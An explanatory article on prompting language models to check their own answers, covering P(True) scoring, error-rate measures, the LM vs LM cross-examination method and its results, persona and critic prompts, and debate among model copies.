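# How language models check their own answers when prompted to

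## What self-examination is and how its success is measured

Self-examination means prompting a language model to check its own output. A user asks the model a question, then asks it to judge whether its answer is correct. The check involves no retraining, search engine, answer key or second model. Researchers also call this self-verification or self-evaluation.

Self-examination is appealing mostly because it is convenient. Language models state falsehoods as fluently as truths, and a check that uses only the model already at hand can require as little as one more request. The verdict can then be used to decide whether to show the answer to the user, send it to a human reviewer, or try again. All of these uses need a verdict that depends on whether the answer is right, but a check can be "80% accurate" without meeting this requirement at all.

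### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. To write, it adds one token, takes in the lengthened text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training on text. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, usually on examples of one kind of task.

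The prompt is the text a user supplies. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces the next token: the prompt, any earlier exchange in the same conversation, and whatever the model has written so far. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token.

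In self-examination, a model produces an answer and then judges it, using the same weights for both. The model is the generator when it produces the answer and the checker when it judges it, and only the context differs between the two roles. Some designs add the check to the conversation that produced the answer, while others use a fresh context, which is a new conversation without that exchange. A check is zero-shot if it uses only instructions, without fine-tuning or worked examples in the prompt.

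### Three methods that resemble it

Self-examination is different from checking against outside evidence. The difference is clearest with computer code, because a program can be run. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) samples several candidate programs for each task and runs each through an external verifier, which reports whether the program passes all its tests. A failed test counts against the program even if the model would have reread it and judged it correct. Searching the web also brings in new information, as does asking a model with different weights, which may make different mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates three cases in its study of 37 models: a model checking its own solutions, those of another model in the same family, and those of a model from a different family.

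Checking by a model trained for that task is also not self-examination, even if the checker shares its weights with the generator. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models verified their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. This is good evidence that the training works, but it gives little reason to expect the same improvement from a well-worded prompt to an ordinary model. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) makes a similar distinction between its zero-shot method for checking mathematical reasoning and methods that need worked examples, external resources or a trained verifier.

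Self-correction adds a revision to the verdict. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, ran the two as separate steps. They first prompted the model to judge whether its answer was correct, then prompted it to give what it now judged to be the correct answer. Researchers call self-correction intrinsic when the model receives no outside feedback. A model can flag a wrong answer and then replace it with another wrong one, so the gains and losses from revising need to be measured separately.

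### "Are you sure?" and P(True)

The simplest self-check is to ask the model whether it is sure, as many chatbot users have done. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) used this check in *LM vs LM* as a baseline for a longer cross-examination. Directly after the model stated a factual claim, they asked "Are you sure regarding the correctness of your claim?" and requested a yes or no, which they took as the verdict. Kumaran and colleagues used a close variant. In a new prompt, they showed the model the question, then its reply under the label "Your answer", and asked for a single letter, Y or N.

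A model that barely favours "yes" gives the same yes-or-no reply as one that overwhelmingly favours it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True), a measure that captures this difference. The prompt repeats the question, presents the model's own answer as a "proposed answer", and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The researchers then read off the probability the model gives to each option as the next token, instead of letting it write out a verdict.

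The method is still in use with small changes. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, has the model reply with the word True or False directly, and adds up the probability of the common spellings of each word (capitalised, with a leading space, and so on). If T is the total for "True" and F the total for "False", then

P(True) = T / (T + F).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to the spellings of "True", 0.15 to those of "False", and the rest to other words. P(True) is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. To turn this score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold and accept only the answers that score above it.

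Kadavath and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 and found that their largest model's answers scoring above it were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Much of the optimism about self-evaluation comes from this result, but the prompts included worked examples, as many as twenty. Without examples, the scores were typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. (A well-calibrated score of 0.8 belongs to answers that are right 80% of the time.) *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* also uses the name "P(True)", but for the share of sampled programs that pass their tests, which involves no self-judgment.

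### Counting right and wrong verdicts

An answer is right or wrong, and the checker passes or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. *LUMOS* (2026), which includes self-verification among its measures of what a model knows, calculates its scores from the counts of these outcomes. To count them, the researcher needs the correct answers, which the checker must not see.

Since the purpose of a check is to catch errors, a "positive" here is a wrong answer that the checker flags. The measures are then:

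- **False acceptance rate:** the share of wrong answers that the checker passes.
- **False rejection rate:** the share of right answers that the checker rejects.
- **Recall:** the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, which is one minus the false acceptance rate.
- **Precision:** of all the answers that the checker flags, the share that really are wrong.
- **F1:** the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays low if either of them is low.

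Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. One checker passes all 1,000. A more selective checker passes 60 of the 200 wrong answers (a false acceptance rate of 30%) and rejects 80 of the 800 right ones (a false rejection rate of 10%).

| | Passes everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 0 | 140 |
| Wrong answers passed | 200 | 60 |
| Right answers flagged | 0 | 80 |
| Right answers passed | 800 | 720 |
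| Accuracy (correct verdicts) | 80% | 86% |
| Recall | 0% | 70% |
| Precision | undefined | 63.6% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Right answers among those passed | 80% | 92.3% |

The two checkers differ by six points in accuracy, even though one of them passes every answer. That checker scores 80% because 80% of the generator's answers were right. The worse checker can even have the higher accuracy. If the selective checker rejected 20% of the right answers instead of 10%, its accuracy would fall to 78%, below the other checker's 80%, yet 91.4% of the answers it passed would still be right.

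### What a "pass" is worth

A user who sees only the verdict wants to know how likely a passed answer is to be right, which is shown in the last row of the table. Before any check, 80% of answers are right. Of the 780 answers that the selective checker passes, 720 are right, or 92.3%. The other checker passes everything, so the figure stays at 80%. Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as the share of passed answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It is 12.3 points for the selective checker and zero for the other. In their experiments, models that were better at solving the problems tended to check answers more accurately, but they did not tend to gain more from checking their own work.

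How reliable a pass is also depends on how often the generator errs. If half of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the selective checker's two error rates stay the same, only 75% of the answers it passes are right. If just 50 are wrong, more than 98% of the passed answers are right, but most flags are mistaken, since the checker flags 95 right answers and 35 wrong ones. A precision or pass rate measured on hard questions therefore does not carry over to easy ones, and the checker's error rates may also change.

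Many papers call an *accepted* answer the positive, as Lu and colleagues do. In their work, "false positive rate" means the false acceptance rate, and "precision" means the share of accepted answers that are right. The choice of convention also changes F1. When accepted answers are the positives, the checker that passes everything has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.89, against 0.91 for the selective checker. When flagged errors are the positives, the same two checkers have F1 scores of 0 and 0.67.

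A model asked to check answers may approve nearly all of them, whether or not they are correct. When researchers directly prompted GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model, to verify whole mathematical solutions, it accepted 98% of the correct solutions and 98% of the incorrect ones on a set of grade-school problems. On a set of competition problems, it accepted every solution, correct or not. Miao and colleagues, who cite these figures, describe such a check as "providing no useful information".

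More recent checks do better, though they still lean towards passing answers. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on about 7,200 trivia questions, of which it answered 75.5% correctly. When asked to verify its answers, the model passed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would pass roughly 740 right ones and 167 wrong ones, so a pass raises the chance that an answer is right from 75.5% to about 82%. A rejection is much stronger evidence, since about 84% of the rejected answers would be wrong.

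Cohen and colleagues had found the same lopsided pattern when they asked ChatGPT "Are you sure?". Across four sets of factual questions, its precision was 78% to 85%, but its recall was only 18% to 36%. The claims it withdrew were usually false, but it kept most of its false claims. On the trivia set, 77% of all its claims were correct, compared with about 80% of those it confirmed with a "yes". For factual questions like these, a user can learn something from a "no" but little from a "yes".

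Results were worse for medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models on questions about medical images, then had each model judge its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken. The false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

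### Scoring without a threshold

Precision, recall and the two error rates are calculated from verdicts, but P(True) is a score. For scores, researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging an answer changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher P(True) than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

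AUROC measures only how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones. If every right answer scored 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a checker with its threshold at 0.5 would pass every error. Zero-shot scores that cluster near 50% make this a practical problem. A good AUROC shows that some threshold could separate many of the errors from the right answers, but finding it requires questions with known answers, which a user who simply asks the model to check itself does not have.

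Measured values vary widely. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found AUROCs for P(True) from 0.53 to 0.85 across four open models and two sets of questions, with lower values on errors that a model repeats every time it answers. In Phalod's tests, the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen-7B scored 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, but 0.667 on TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite common misconceptions. The much smaller TinyLlama scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, worse than guessing. Rephrasing the check as an audit raised another small model's score on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

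Phalod also compared the self-check with the probability the model gave to its answer when choosing it, which requires no second prompt. One version of this signal averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens. Qwen-7B's self-check did much better than this average on the science questions, scoring 0.886 to 0.555. Another version adds up the log-probabilities, and on TruthfulQA this sum was often a better guide than the self-check.

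## One model as examiner and examinee

Asking a model "Are you sure?" requests only a verdict and leaves most wrong answers uncorrected. A longer check involves asking the model further questions about its answer and looking for contradictions. The same model can also write those questions. It then acts as both the examinee (the generator), which made the claim and answers questions about it, and the examiner (the checker), which asks the questions and gives the verdict.

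### Two transcripts, one set of weights

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and whose turn it is. The system turn, at the top, holds standing instructions, usually from the developer of an application. User turns hold what the user typed, and assistant turns hold the model's replies. Fine-tuning trains the model to write a reply whenever the text ends with the tokens that open an assistant turn. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the program that runs the chat supplies the whole transcript each time.

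The "user" can therefore be another program, or the same model in a different conversation. A small program can run an examination by keeping two transcripts, one that opens with a role prompt for the examiner and one that opens with a role prompt for the examinee. Neither transcript contains the other's role prompt. The program has the model continue the examiner's transcript to produce a question, then copies the question into the examinee's transcript as a user turn. It then has the model continue the examinee's transcript and copies the answer back into the examiner's transcript as a user turn.

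Write p_θ(· | x) for the probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to the possible continuations of a context x. Let E be the examiner's transcript and R the examinee's. In each round, the program samples a question q and an answer a:

q ~ p_θ(· | E)

a ~ p_θ(· | R + q)

It then adds q and a to both transcripts. After a few rounds, E and R contain the same questions and answers, but they open with different instructions and their turn labels are swapped. The weights θ are the same in both lines, so the examiner has no facts that the examinee lacks. Questioning is useful only if a new context leads the model to give an answer that conflicts with the claim or to judge the claim better.

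A simpler design has the model write both parts in a single reply. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which first argued for an answer and then played a sceptical verifier. The verifier accepted every answer until the researchers changed the prompt to require at least one challenge.

Where a request appears in a conversation can affect how a model responds, even when the wording stays the same. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested models that take in both images and text. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers swapped in another and asked it to look again. Accuracy recovered fully when they ended the model's turn and put the request in a new user turn, but not when they put the request inside the model's unfinished turn. Adding turn markers without a meaningful instruction had almost no effect. This suggests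 that a request from the user can prompt a re-examination that the model's own text does not, though the result may not carry over to recalling facts, since the task was to look at an image again.

### Cross-examination step by step

The best-known procedure of this kind is the cross-examination in *LM vs LM*, which Cohen and colleagues modelled on the questioning of a witness in court. In outline:

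```
claim     = model(question, "phrase your answer as a claim")
E         = examiner's setup prompt + claim
R         = claim

questions = model(E)                          # examiner
answers   = model(R + questions)              # examinee
add questions and answers to E and R

repeat up to 5 times:
    reply = model(E + "any follow-up questions, yes or no?")
    if reply is not "yes": leave the loop
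    questions = model(E + "what are they?")   # examiner
    answers   = model(R + questions)          # examinee
    add questions and answers to E and R

verdict   = model(E + "is the claim correct or incorrect?")
if verdict is "correct": accept the claim
otherwise: reject it
```

The first line turns an answer into a claim that can be true or false by itself. For example, when asked where Bailey Peninsula is, the model must reply with a full sentence. If the question is a sentence with a gap, the claim is the completed sentence.

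The setup prompt then gives the examiner its task. ChatGPT gets a neutral instruction to verify the claim by asking short questions, and to keep asking until it is sure. The prompt adds, "I will reply to you with the answers to these", so the examinee's answers are presented to ChatGPT as if they came from the user. GPT-3 gets a more hostile instruction to imagine trying to prove the claim wrong. Because the wording and the model vary together, comparing the two models doesn't show what effect the wording has. The examinee's role prompt is the single line "Please answer the following questions regarding your claim". The examinee doesn't start with a fresh context, since it is shown the claim and told that the claim is its own.

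In the first version of the paper, from May 2023, Cohen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner first asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is, whether Hera is connected with marriage, and which other deities are. The examinee replies that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus. It adds that Hera is the wife of Zeus and the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family, and that Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia are also linked to marriage. The examiner follows up once, asking for more about Hymenaeus, and the examinee confirms that he is the god of marriage. The examiner concludes that the claim is incorrect.

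The first question exposed the contradiction, but it does little more than rephrase the claim as a question, so asking again might have worked as well. Whether the claim was an error is also debatable, since Hera is the goddess of marriage and the verdict depends on reading "god" as excluding goddesses. The published version, from December 2023, uses a different example, the claim that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard.

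Another transcript shows how much can depend on such judgments. ChatGPT claimed that Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". When questioned, it named two co-writers, and the examiner rejected the claim. In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues label the original claim correct. In the published version, they call it partly correct, count it as incorrect, and present the transcript as a success.

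### Results on four sets of questions

Cohen and colleagues tested the procedure on models that are now several generations old. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) each examined their own claims. ChatGPT also examined claims by LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta that worked poorly as an examiner. The researchers drew 1,000 random questions from each of four sets: LAMA (facts, mostly as sentences to complete), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (queries from real users) and PopQA (facts about people, works and places, rephrased as questions). They marked a claim as right if it contained the reference answer, then reviewed the rest by hand. They also removed ambiguous claims.

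They compared cross-examination with four simpler checks:

- **"Are you sure?"**, asked directly after the claim.
- **An "I don't know" option**, which tells the model to use those words if it is unsure. The researchers counted each "I don't know" as a rejection.
- **The same option with worked examples**, some of them questions that the model had previously got wrong. ChatGPT often failed to follow this format, so only the other two models have results for it.
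- **Token probabilities**, multiplied together over the answer, with a threshold tuned on questions with known answers. ChatGPT's interface did not reveal these probabilities.

The table gives the results for ChatGPT examining itself. F1 runs from 0 to 100, with flagged errors as the positives. The row for rejecting everything is calculated from the share of claims that were right and does not come from the paper.

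| | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims before any check | 80.9% | 77.2% | 53.3% | 45.6% |
| F1: reject everything | 32.1 | 37.1 | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| F1: "Are you sure?" | 38.6 | 29.2 | 43.3 | 49.1 |
| F1: "I don't know" option | 50.7 | 56.2 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| F1: cross-examination without follow-ups | 75.1 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| F1: cross-examination, one run | 76.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
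| F1: cross-examination, majority of three runs | 80.8 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 85.4 |

Two of the paper's F1 scores do not match the precision and recall printed with them. For "Are you sure?" on PopQA, the paper gives an F1 of 63.9, but its precision of 78.4% and recall of 35.7% yield 49.1, the figure used in the table. For a single cross-examination on Natural Questions, the paper gives an F1 of 77.7, but its precision and recall yield 74.7. It is unclear which of those numbers is misprinted.

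The paper's headline comparison is on PopQA, where cross-examination scored 85.4 and the simpler checks scored at most 65.2. This makes cross-examination look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, the 85.4 comes from a vote over three complete examinations, and a single examination scored 80.2. Second, the simpler checks are weak baselines. ChatGPT got more than half of PopQA wrong, so a checker that rejected every claim would score 70.5, more than either simpler check. A single cross-examination still beats rejecting every claim by about ten points on PopQA, and by far more on LAMA and TriviaQA, where errors are rarer.

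Most of the improvement is in recall, which was at most 36% for "Are you sure?". One cross-examination caught 71–77% of ChatGPT's wrong claims, and a vote over three runs caught 76–84%. When GPT-3 examined itself, recall rose from 18–23% with "Are you sure?" to 65–70% with a single cross-examination. Token probabilities caught up to 86% of GPT-3's errors on LAMA, but only 39% of the claims flagged this way were wrong.

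Claims that passed the three-run vote were therefore much more likely to be correct. On PopQA, 45.6% of ChatGPT's original claims were correct, compared with 53.5% of those it confirmed when asked "Are you sure?" and 81.7% of those that passed the vote. On TriviaQA, where "Are you sure?" had barely raised the figure, 94.4% of the claims that passed the vote were correct. However, the vote rejected more correct claims on some datasets. On Natural Questions, it rejected about 12% of them, compared with 4% for "Are you sure?".

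When ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, the three-run vote reached F1 scores of 78 to 83, close to the range for ChatGPT examining itself. But LLaMA-7B was wrong much more often than ChatGPT, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

### Follow-ups, votes and missing verdicts

Cohen and colleagues also ran the procedure without its follow-up stage and report a large loss. GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3, but the 78.0 comes from a vote over three runs. Those runs differed because the researchers sampled the follow-up questions at random, so without follow-ups the runs would hardly differ. A single run with follow-ups is therefore the fairer comparison, and it scored 68.5, almost the same as without them.

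In a single run, the follow-up stage added between 0.2 and 3.9 points for GPT-3, with the largest gain on PopQA. For ChatGPT, it added one to three points on LAMA, TriviaQA and PopQA. Moving from one run to three added between 4 and 10 points for GPT-3, so repetition raised the score more than the follow-up questions within a run did.

The experiment does not compare the examiner with a simpler check that samples the answer to the original question several times and looks for disagreement. Such a check would also use repetition, but without an examiner. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from good questions and how much from giving the model more chances to contradict itself. Cohen and colleagues note that further analysis is needed to determine whether the examiner really uses the answers it collects when it reaches a verdict.

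The procedure also rejected a claim when the examiner ended without saying "correct" or "incorrect". This happened in 14.8% of ChatGPT's examinations of itself and 9.1% of GPT-3's. The paper's accuracy and error figures imply that ChatGPT rejected roughly 32% of its claims in a single run, averaged over the four sets. If the 14.8% refers to the same runs, nearly half of ChatGPT's rejections were due to missing verdicts.

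Claims were more likely to be wrong when the examiner reached no verdict. Even if every mistaken rejection had come from a missing verdict, more than 60% of the claims without a verdict would still have been wrong, compared with about 36% of all claims. Treating missing verdicts as passes instead of rejections would have lost much of the method's recall.

### Which questions exposed errors

Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, 48 by each model, to see what questions the examiners generated. Half of the examinations had ended in the right verdict. The examiners had no list of tactics to follow, yet a few kinds of question came up repeatedly.

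In about 60% of the examinations, the examiner rephrased the claim as a question. For example, given the claim that the first *Fast and Furious* film came out in 2001, it asked for the year of release. In about half of the examinations, it asked nearly the same question twice in different words, which can reveal contradictions in the examinee's answers.

Another kind of question asks about something that must be true if the claim is true. For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, the examiner asked whether Affleck was known for directing any films. Such questions appeared in 87.5% of ChatGPT's correct detections and 70% of GPT-3's. This is the strongest association in the analysis, but the paper gives no comparable figure for examinations that missed an error, so the questions may have been just as common in those.

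The examiner could also break the claim into parts. To check which of the Pevensie children in the Narnia books is the second oldest, ChatGPT asked for their birth order, then their ages, then who came second in the list. About 75% of ChatGPT's examinations included a breakdown like this, compared with 10% of GPT-3's. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this may explain ChatGPT's better results. But within each model's own examinations, breakdowns were associated with success only for GPT-3, where they appeared in 33% of correct detections. For ChatGPT the figure was 70%, slightly below the share of all its examinations that included one.

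In about 30% of cases, the examiner asked for evidence. Such requests can lead to errors when the examinee has no sources to consult. In one transcript from the first version of the paper, GPT-3 had correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When the examiner asked which club he joined that year, GPT-3 answered Sporting CP, the club he was leaving. When asked for proof, it cited official documents and news reports of a move to Sporting. The examiner took this as evidence and rejected the true claim. Most of the errors that the procedure missed were also due to wrong answers from the examinee.

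Writing useful questions is itself a weak point. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) rated the follow-up questions that automatic systems wrote about models' explanations. The best system used the open model Llama 3 to pick out information and write the questions. Of its questions, 45% received the top mark from at least two evaluators, and 30% were failures.

### The cost in model calls

Cohen and colleagues name cost as a limitation but do not count the calls, which can be roughly estimated from the procedure. An examination with no follow-ups takes four calls after the claim: one for the questions, one for the answers, one to ask about follow-ups and one for the verdict. Each follow-up round adds three more. ChatGPT averaged seven questions and 1.9 follow-up rounds per examination, or about ten calls. An examination with all five follow-up rounds takes 18 calls, and a three-run vote takes about 29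 on average.

These figures assume that the examinee answers each batch of questions together, as it does in the ChatGPT transcripts. Sending the questions one at a time, as the paper describes, would take more calls. Asking "Are you sure?" takes one extra call. The later calls in an examination are also longer than the first, because each has to include the transcript so far.

### Claims that a model made false on request

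The researchers also built a test set of only wrong claims, called Falsehoods. They told GPT-3 and ChatGPT to answer the questions incorrectly and checked that the reference answer did not appear in the result. An examiner should reject all of these claims. In a single run, ChatGPT rejected between 84% and 98% of its own claims and GPT-3 rejected between 66% and 98%, depending on the question set.

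These rates are weak evidence of how well a model catches its honest mistakes. A model told to answer wrongly can often use the right answer to avoid giving it. That answer is then available when the examiner asks about the subject, and it contradicts the claim. Honest mistakes, however, tend to occur when the model cannot produce the right answer.

On TriviaQA, Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT rejected 98% of the false claims it had written on request but only 72% of its genuine errors. On the other three datasets, the gap was 12 to 16 points. GPT-3's gap on TriviaQA was larger, at 98% against 65%, though on LAMA it did slightly worse on the requested false claims than on its genuine errors.

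Many of the made-up claims are also easy to recognize as false. In one, Fontenay is in "the beautiful country of Antarctica", and in another, Apple is the developer of Windows. Some contain telltale wording, such as "definitely" or "I heard that", which comes from the instruction to phrase a wrong answer as an argument. The set contains no true claims, so an examiner that rejected everything would score 100%.

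### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full 2023 procedure on models from 2025 or 2026, though several studies have rerun parts of it or tested similar procedures.

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, ran two of the simpler checks from *LM vs LM*, "Are you sure?" and the "I don't know" option with worked examples, on nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each of the 1,433 questions required combining several facts. GPT-5.1's F1 for "Are you sure?" ranged from 38 to 66 across six question sets. Its scores and accuracy imply that it flagged about a third of its wrong answers on one set (Bamboogle) and a quarter on the hardest (MuSiQue). Both figures lie within ChatGPT's range from 2023. The questions differ, so this comparison doesn't measure progress, but the one-line check clearly still has low recall on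 a newer model.

Madhwal and colleagues then compared the model's direct answer with one it reached through a series of sub-questions, and rejected the direct answer if the two disagreed. Like cross-examination, this method checks for contradictions between answers to different questions. In tests on three of the models, it had a higher F1 than "Are you sure?" in 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, recall on Bamboogle rose from 37% to 90%. The exception was GPT-5.1 on the CRAG question set, where the model often gave the same wrong answer both directly and through sub-questions. Rejecting an answer that failed either check worked best there, with an F1 of 75.

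However, a model other than the one under test helped to write the sub-questions, and people verified each set, whereas an examiner with the same weights has to come up with its own questions. The method also used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with about 1.3 times for "Are you sure?". *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) applies the same principle without prompting the model to play an examiner. Its method, CONFACTCHECK, picks out key facts in a model's response, asks the model questions about them, and compares the new answers with the original text.

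Newer evidence is mixed on whether questioning works better than asking the same question again. Madhwal and colleagues also sampled each direct answer several times and found that disagreement between samples was a precise sign of error but missed most errors. This favours asking different questions. Sedoc and colleagues' results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, were less favourable. In their procedure, a prover breaks its answer into three to five smaller claims, and a verifier with a separate transcript accepts, rejects or challenges them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 77% of answers passed without revision, and 84.2% of those were right. When Sonnet instead answered each question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. A stricter verifier, which had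 to challenge at least once, came close to this result. It passed 65% of answers, and 89.9% of those were right, at about six calls per question.

Haiku and Sonnet have different weights, so pairing them was not self-examination. Sonnet did examine itself in the single-reply version, where it played both parts and had to challenge itself at least once. It passed 63% of answers, of which 83.9% were right, but 70.3% of the answers it did not pass were also right. With Haiku as a separate verifier, 52.2% of the answers that did not pass were right, so not passing was better evidence of error. Sedoc and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of challenging one's own claims. But the two versions differ in weights, transcripts and number of calls. They did not test Sonnet examining Sonnet across two transcripts, which would separate these causes.

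## What assigning a role changes

In cross-examination, the examiner and the examinee share the same weights and differ only in their transcripts and instructions. A role prompt could improve the check in three ways. It could change the question, for example by having the examiner request a date or a name instead of judging a whole claim. It could change the standard, meaning how much doubt is enough to reject an answer. Or it could increase the checker's competence, meaning its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

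A model told to act as a "harsh critic" may catch more wrong answers only because it has become stricter. In that case it will also reject more right answers, as if someone had raised the threshold on a P(True) score. If the role made the model a better judge, it could catch more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. To tell which happened, we need to measure how many right answers the model rejects as well as how many wrong ones it catches.

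### Expert personas

Telling a model that it is an experienced cardiologist might lead it to use knowledge that it would otherwise leave out, but it adds no medical facts to the model's weights. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested expert personas on 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields. GPT-4o mini answered each question once with no role, once with a generic expert role, and twice with a role that an automatic method had picked from a library of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told which prompt had produced them.

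Assigning a role did not improve accuracy, which had an average rating of 4.05 both with no role and with the generic expert, and about 4.0 with the selected roles. Ratings for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to as much as 3.92, but clarity fell from 4.90 to between 4.51 and 4.72. The average rating over all six qualities was slightly higher with no role.

Roles helped most on questions that asked for advice, where the better of the two selection methods scored 4.40, against 4.38 with no role. On questions that asked for an explanation of a concept, it scored 4.32, against 4.44 with no role. It did better than no role in medicine and psychology, and worse in finance, law, science and technology. The selected roles also made answers longer, and role-prompted answers often contained more caveats and specialist terms, which a model acting as judge might wrongly score as expertise.

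Zheng and colleagues, cited by Xiao and colleagues, found that personas in system prompts do not reliably improve accuracy on factual questions. Some personas may reduce it. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave the small open model Qwen2.5-7B five roles: assistant, mathematician, lawyer, economist and programmer. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics averaged 80.5% across the roles, compared with 87.1% in their main tests without personas. On professional medicine questions, a different set of roles made almost no difference (78.9% against 78.7%). These averages do not show whether some roles, such as mathematician, did better than others.

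All of these experiments tested how well a model answers questions, not how well it checks its answers. But if a persona does not help a model answer correctly, there is little reason to expect it to give the model the knowledge needed to recognize a wrong answer.

### Leading and neutral critics

The wording of a role prompt can affect how readily a model judges its own answer to be wrong. *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction* (2024) reports that models told to find mistakes are more likely to conclude that they made one, and so sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. Most prompts in earlier research on self-reflection had this bias, which may help explain why that research reached conflicting conclusions.

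These two prompts, written here as illustrations, show the difference between a leading critic and a neutral one:

- **Leading:** "You are a harsh critic. Find the mistakes in this answer and correct them."
- **Neutral:** "Decide whether this answer is correct. It may be right or wrong. Change it only if you can identify a specific error."

The leading prompt presupposes a mistake and gives the model no obvious way to report that there isn't one. The neutral prompt allows either verdict, but favours keeping the answer because it requires a specific error. In the 2024 study, such conservative prompts led to higher accuracy. In the cross-examination experiments, GPT-3's role prompt was closer to the leading one and ChatGPT's to the neutral one.

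A strict standard does the most harm when the original answers are usually right, because there are more correct answers to reject. Overcorrection may do less harm when the aim is to remove unwanted content, because a harmless reply may still be usable after a needless rewrite. If the model changes a correct diagnosis, however, it introduces an error.

### Hints from a judge or a classmate

A model's check of its own answer may also depend on who raises an objection. *Evaluating Large Language Models through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this by assigning a role to the source of a hint instead of to the model. GPT-4 Turbo was asked to answer a multiple-choice question and state its confidence, then reflect on its answer, then reconsider after a hint such as "My classmate thinks the answer is C". The hint gave either the correct answer or a random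 letter.

On 3,180 questions about Chinese law, the model reached only 33.6% accuracy after reflecting without a hint. The table gives its accuracy after the final step when there was one.

| Source of the hint | Correct hint | Random hint |
|---|---|---|
| No source ("the answer is ...") | 77.1% | 34.7% |
| Judge | 63.6% | 35.4% |
| Lawyer | 52.5% | 38.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo seems to have followed the judge more readily than the lawyer, since the judge's hints helped it more when they were correct and left it less accurate when they were random. It relied most on hints with no named source. On English grammar questions, which it mostly got right without help, its accuracy differed by at most about one point between hints from a teacher and hints from a classmate.

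The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether reconsidering had helped. With random hints from a judge, its average confidence rose from 81% to 92% over the three steps, while its accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.4%. Naming a judge or lawyer lowered its final confidence by at most about two points. The three steps are not a clean before-and-after comparison because they were all in the same prompt, so the model could see the hint before it gave its first answer. Its first answers were already much more accurate when the hint was correct.

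### Debate among copies

Roles can also divide a task among several copies of a model. In multi-agent debate, each agent is an instance of a model with its own transcript. The agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and may then revise their own. A majority vote usually determines the final answer. Because the agents could vote on their first answers without debating, any test of debate has to separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several answers.

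*Debate or Vote* includes a mathematical model of this process. In the model, a question has K possible answers, the first of which is correct. An agent's belief is a list of positive numbers α₁, ..., α_K, one for each answer, with total A. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. They work much like counts of past observations. Each number's share of A is the average probability of its answer, and a larger A makes the probabilities vary less around their averages.

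To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from its Dirichlet distribution, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, its chance of answering correctly is

p = α₁ / A.

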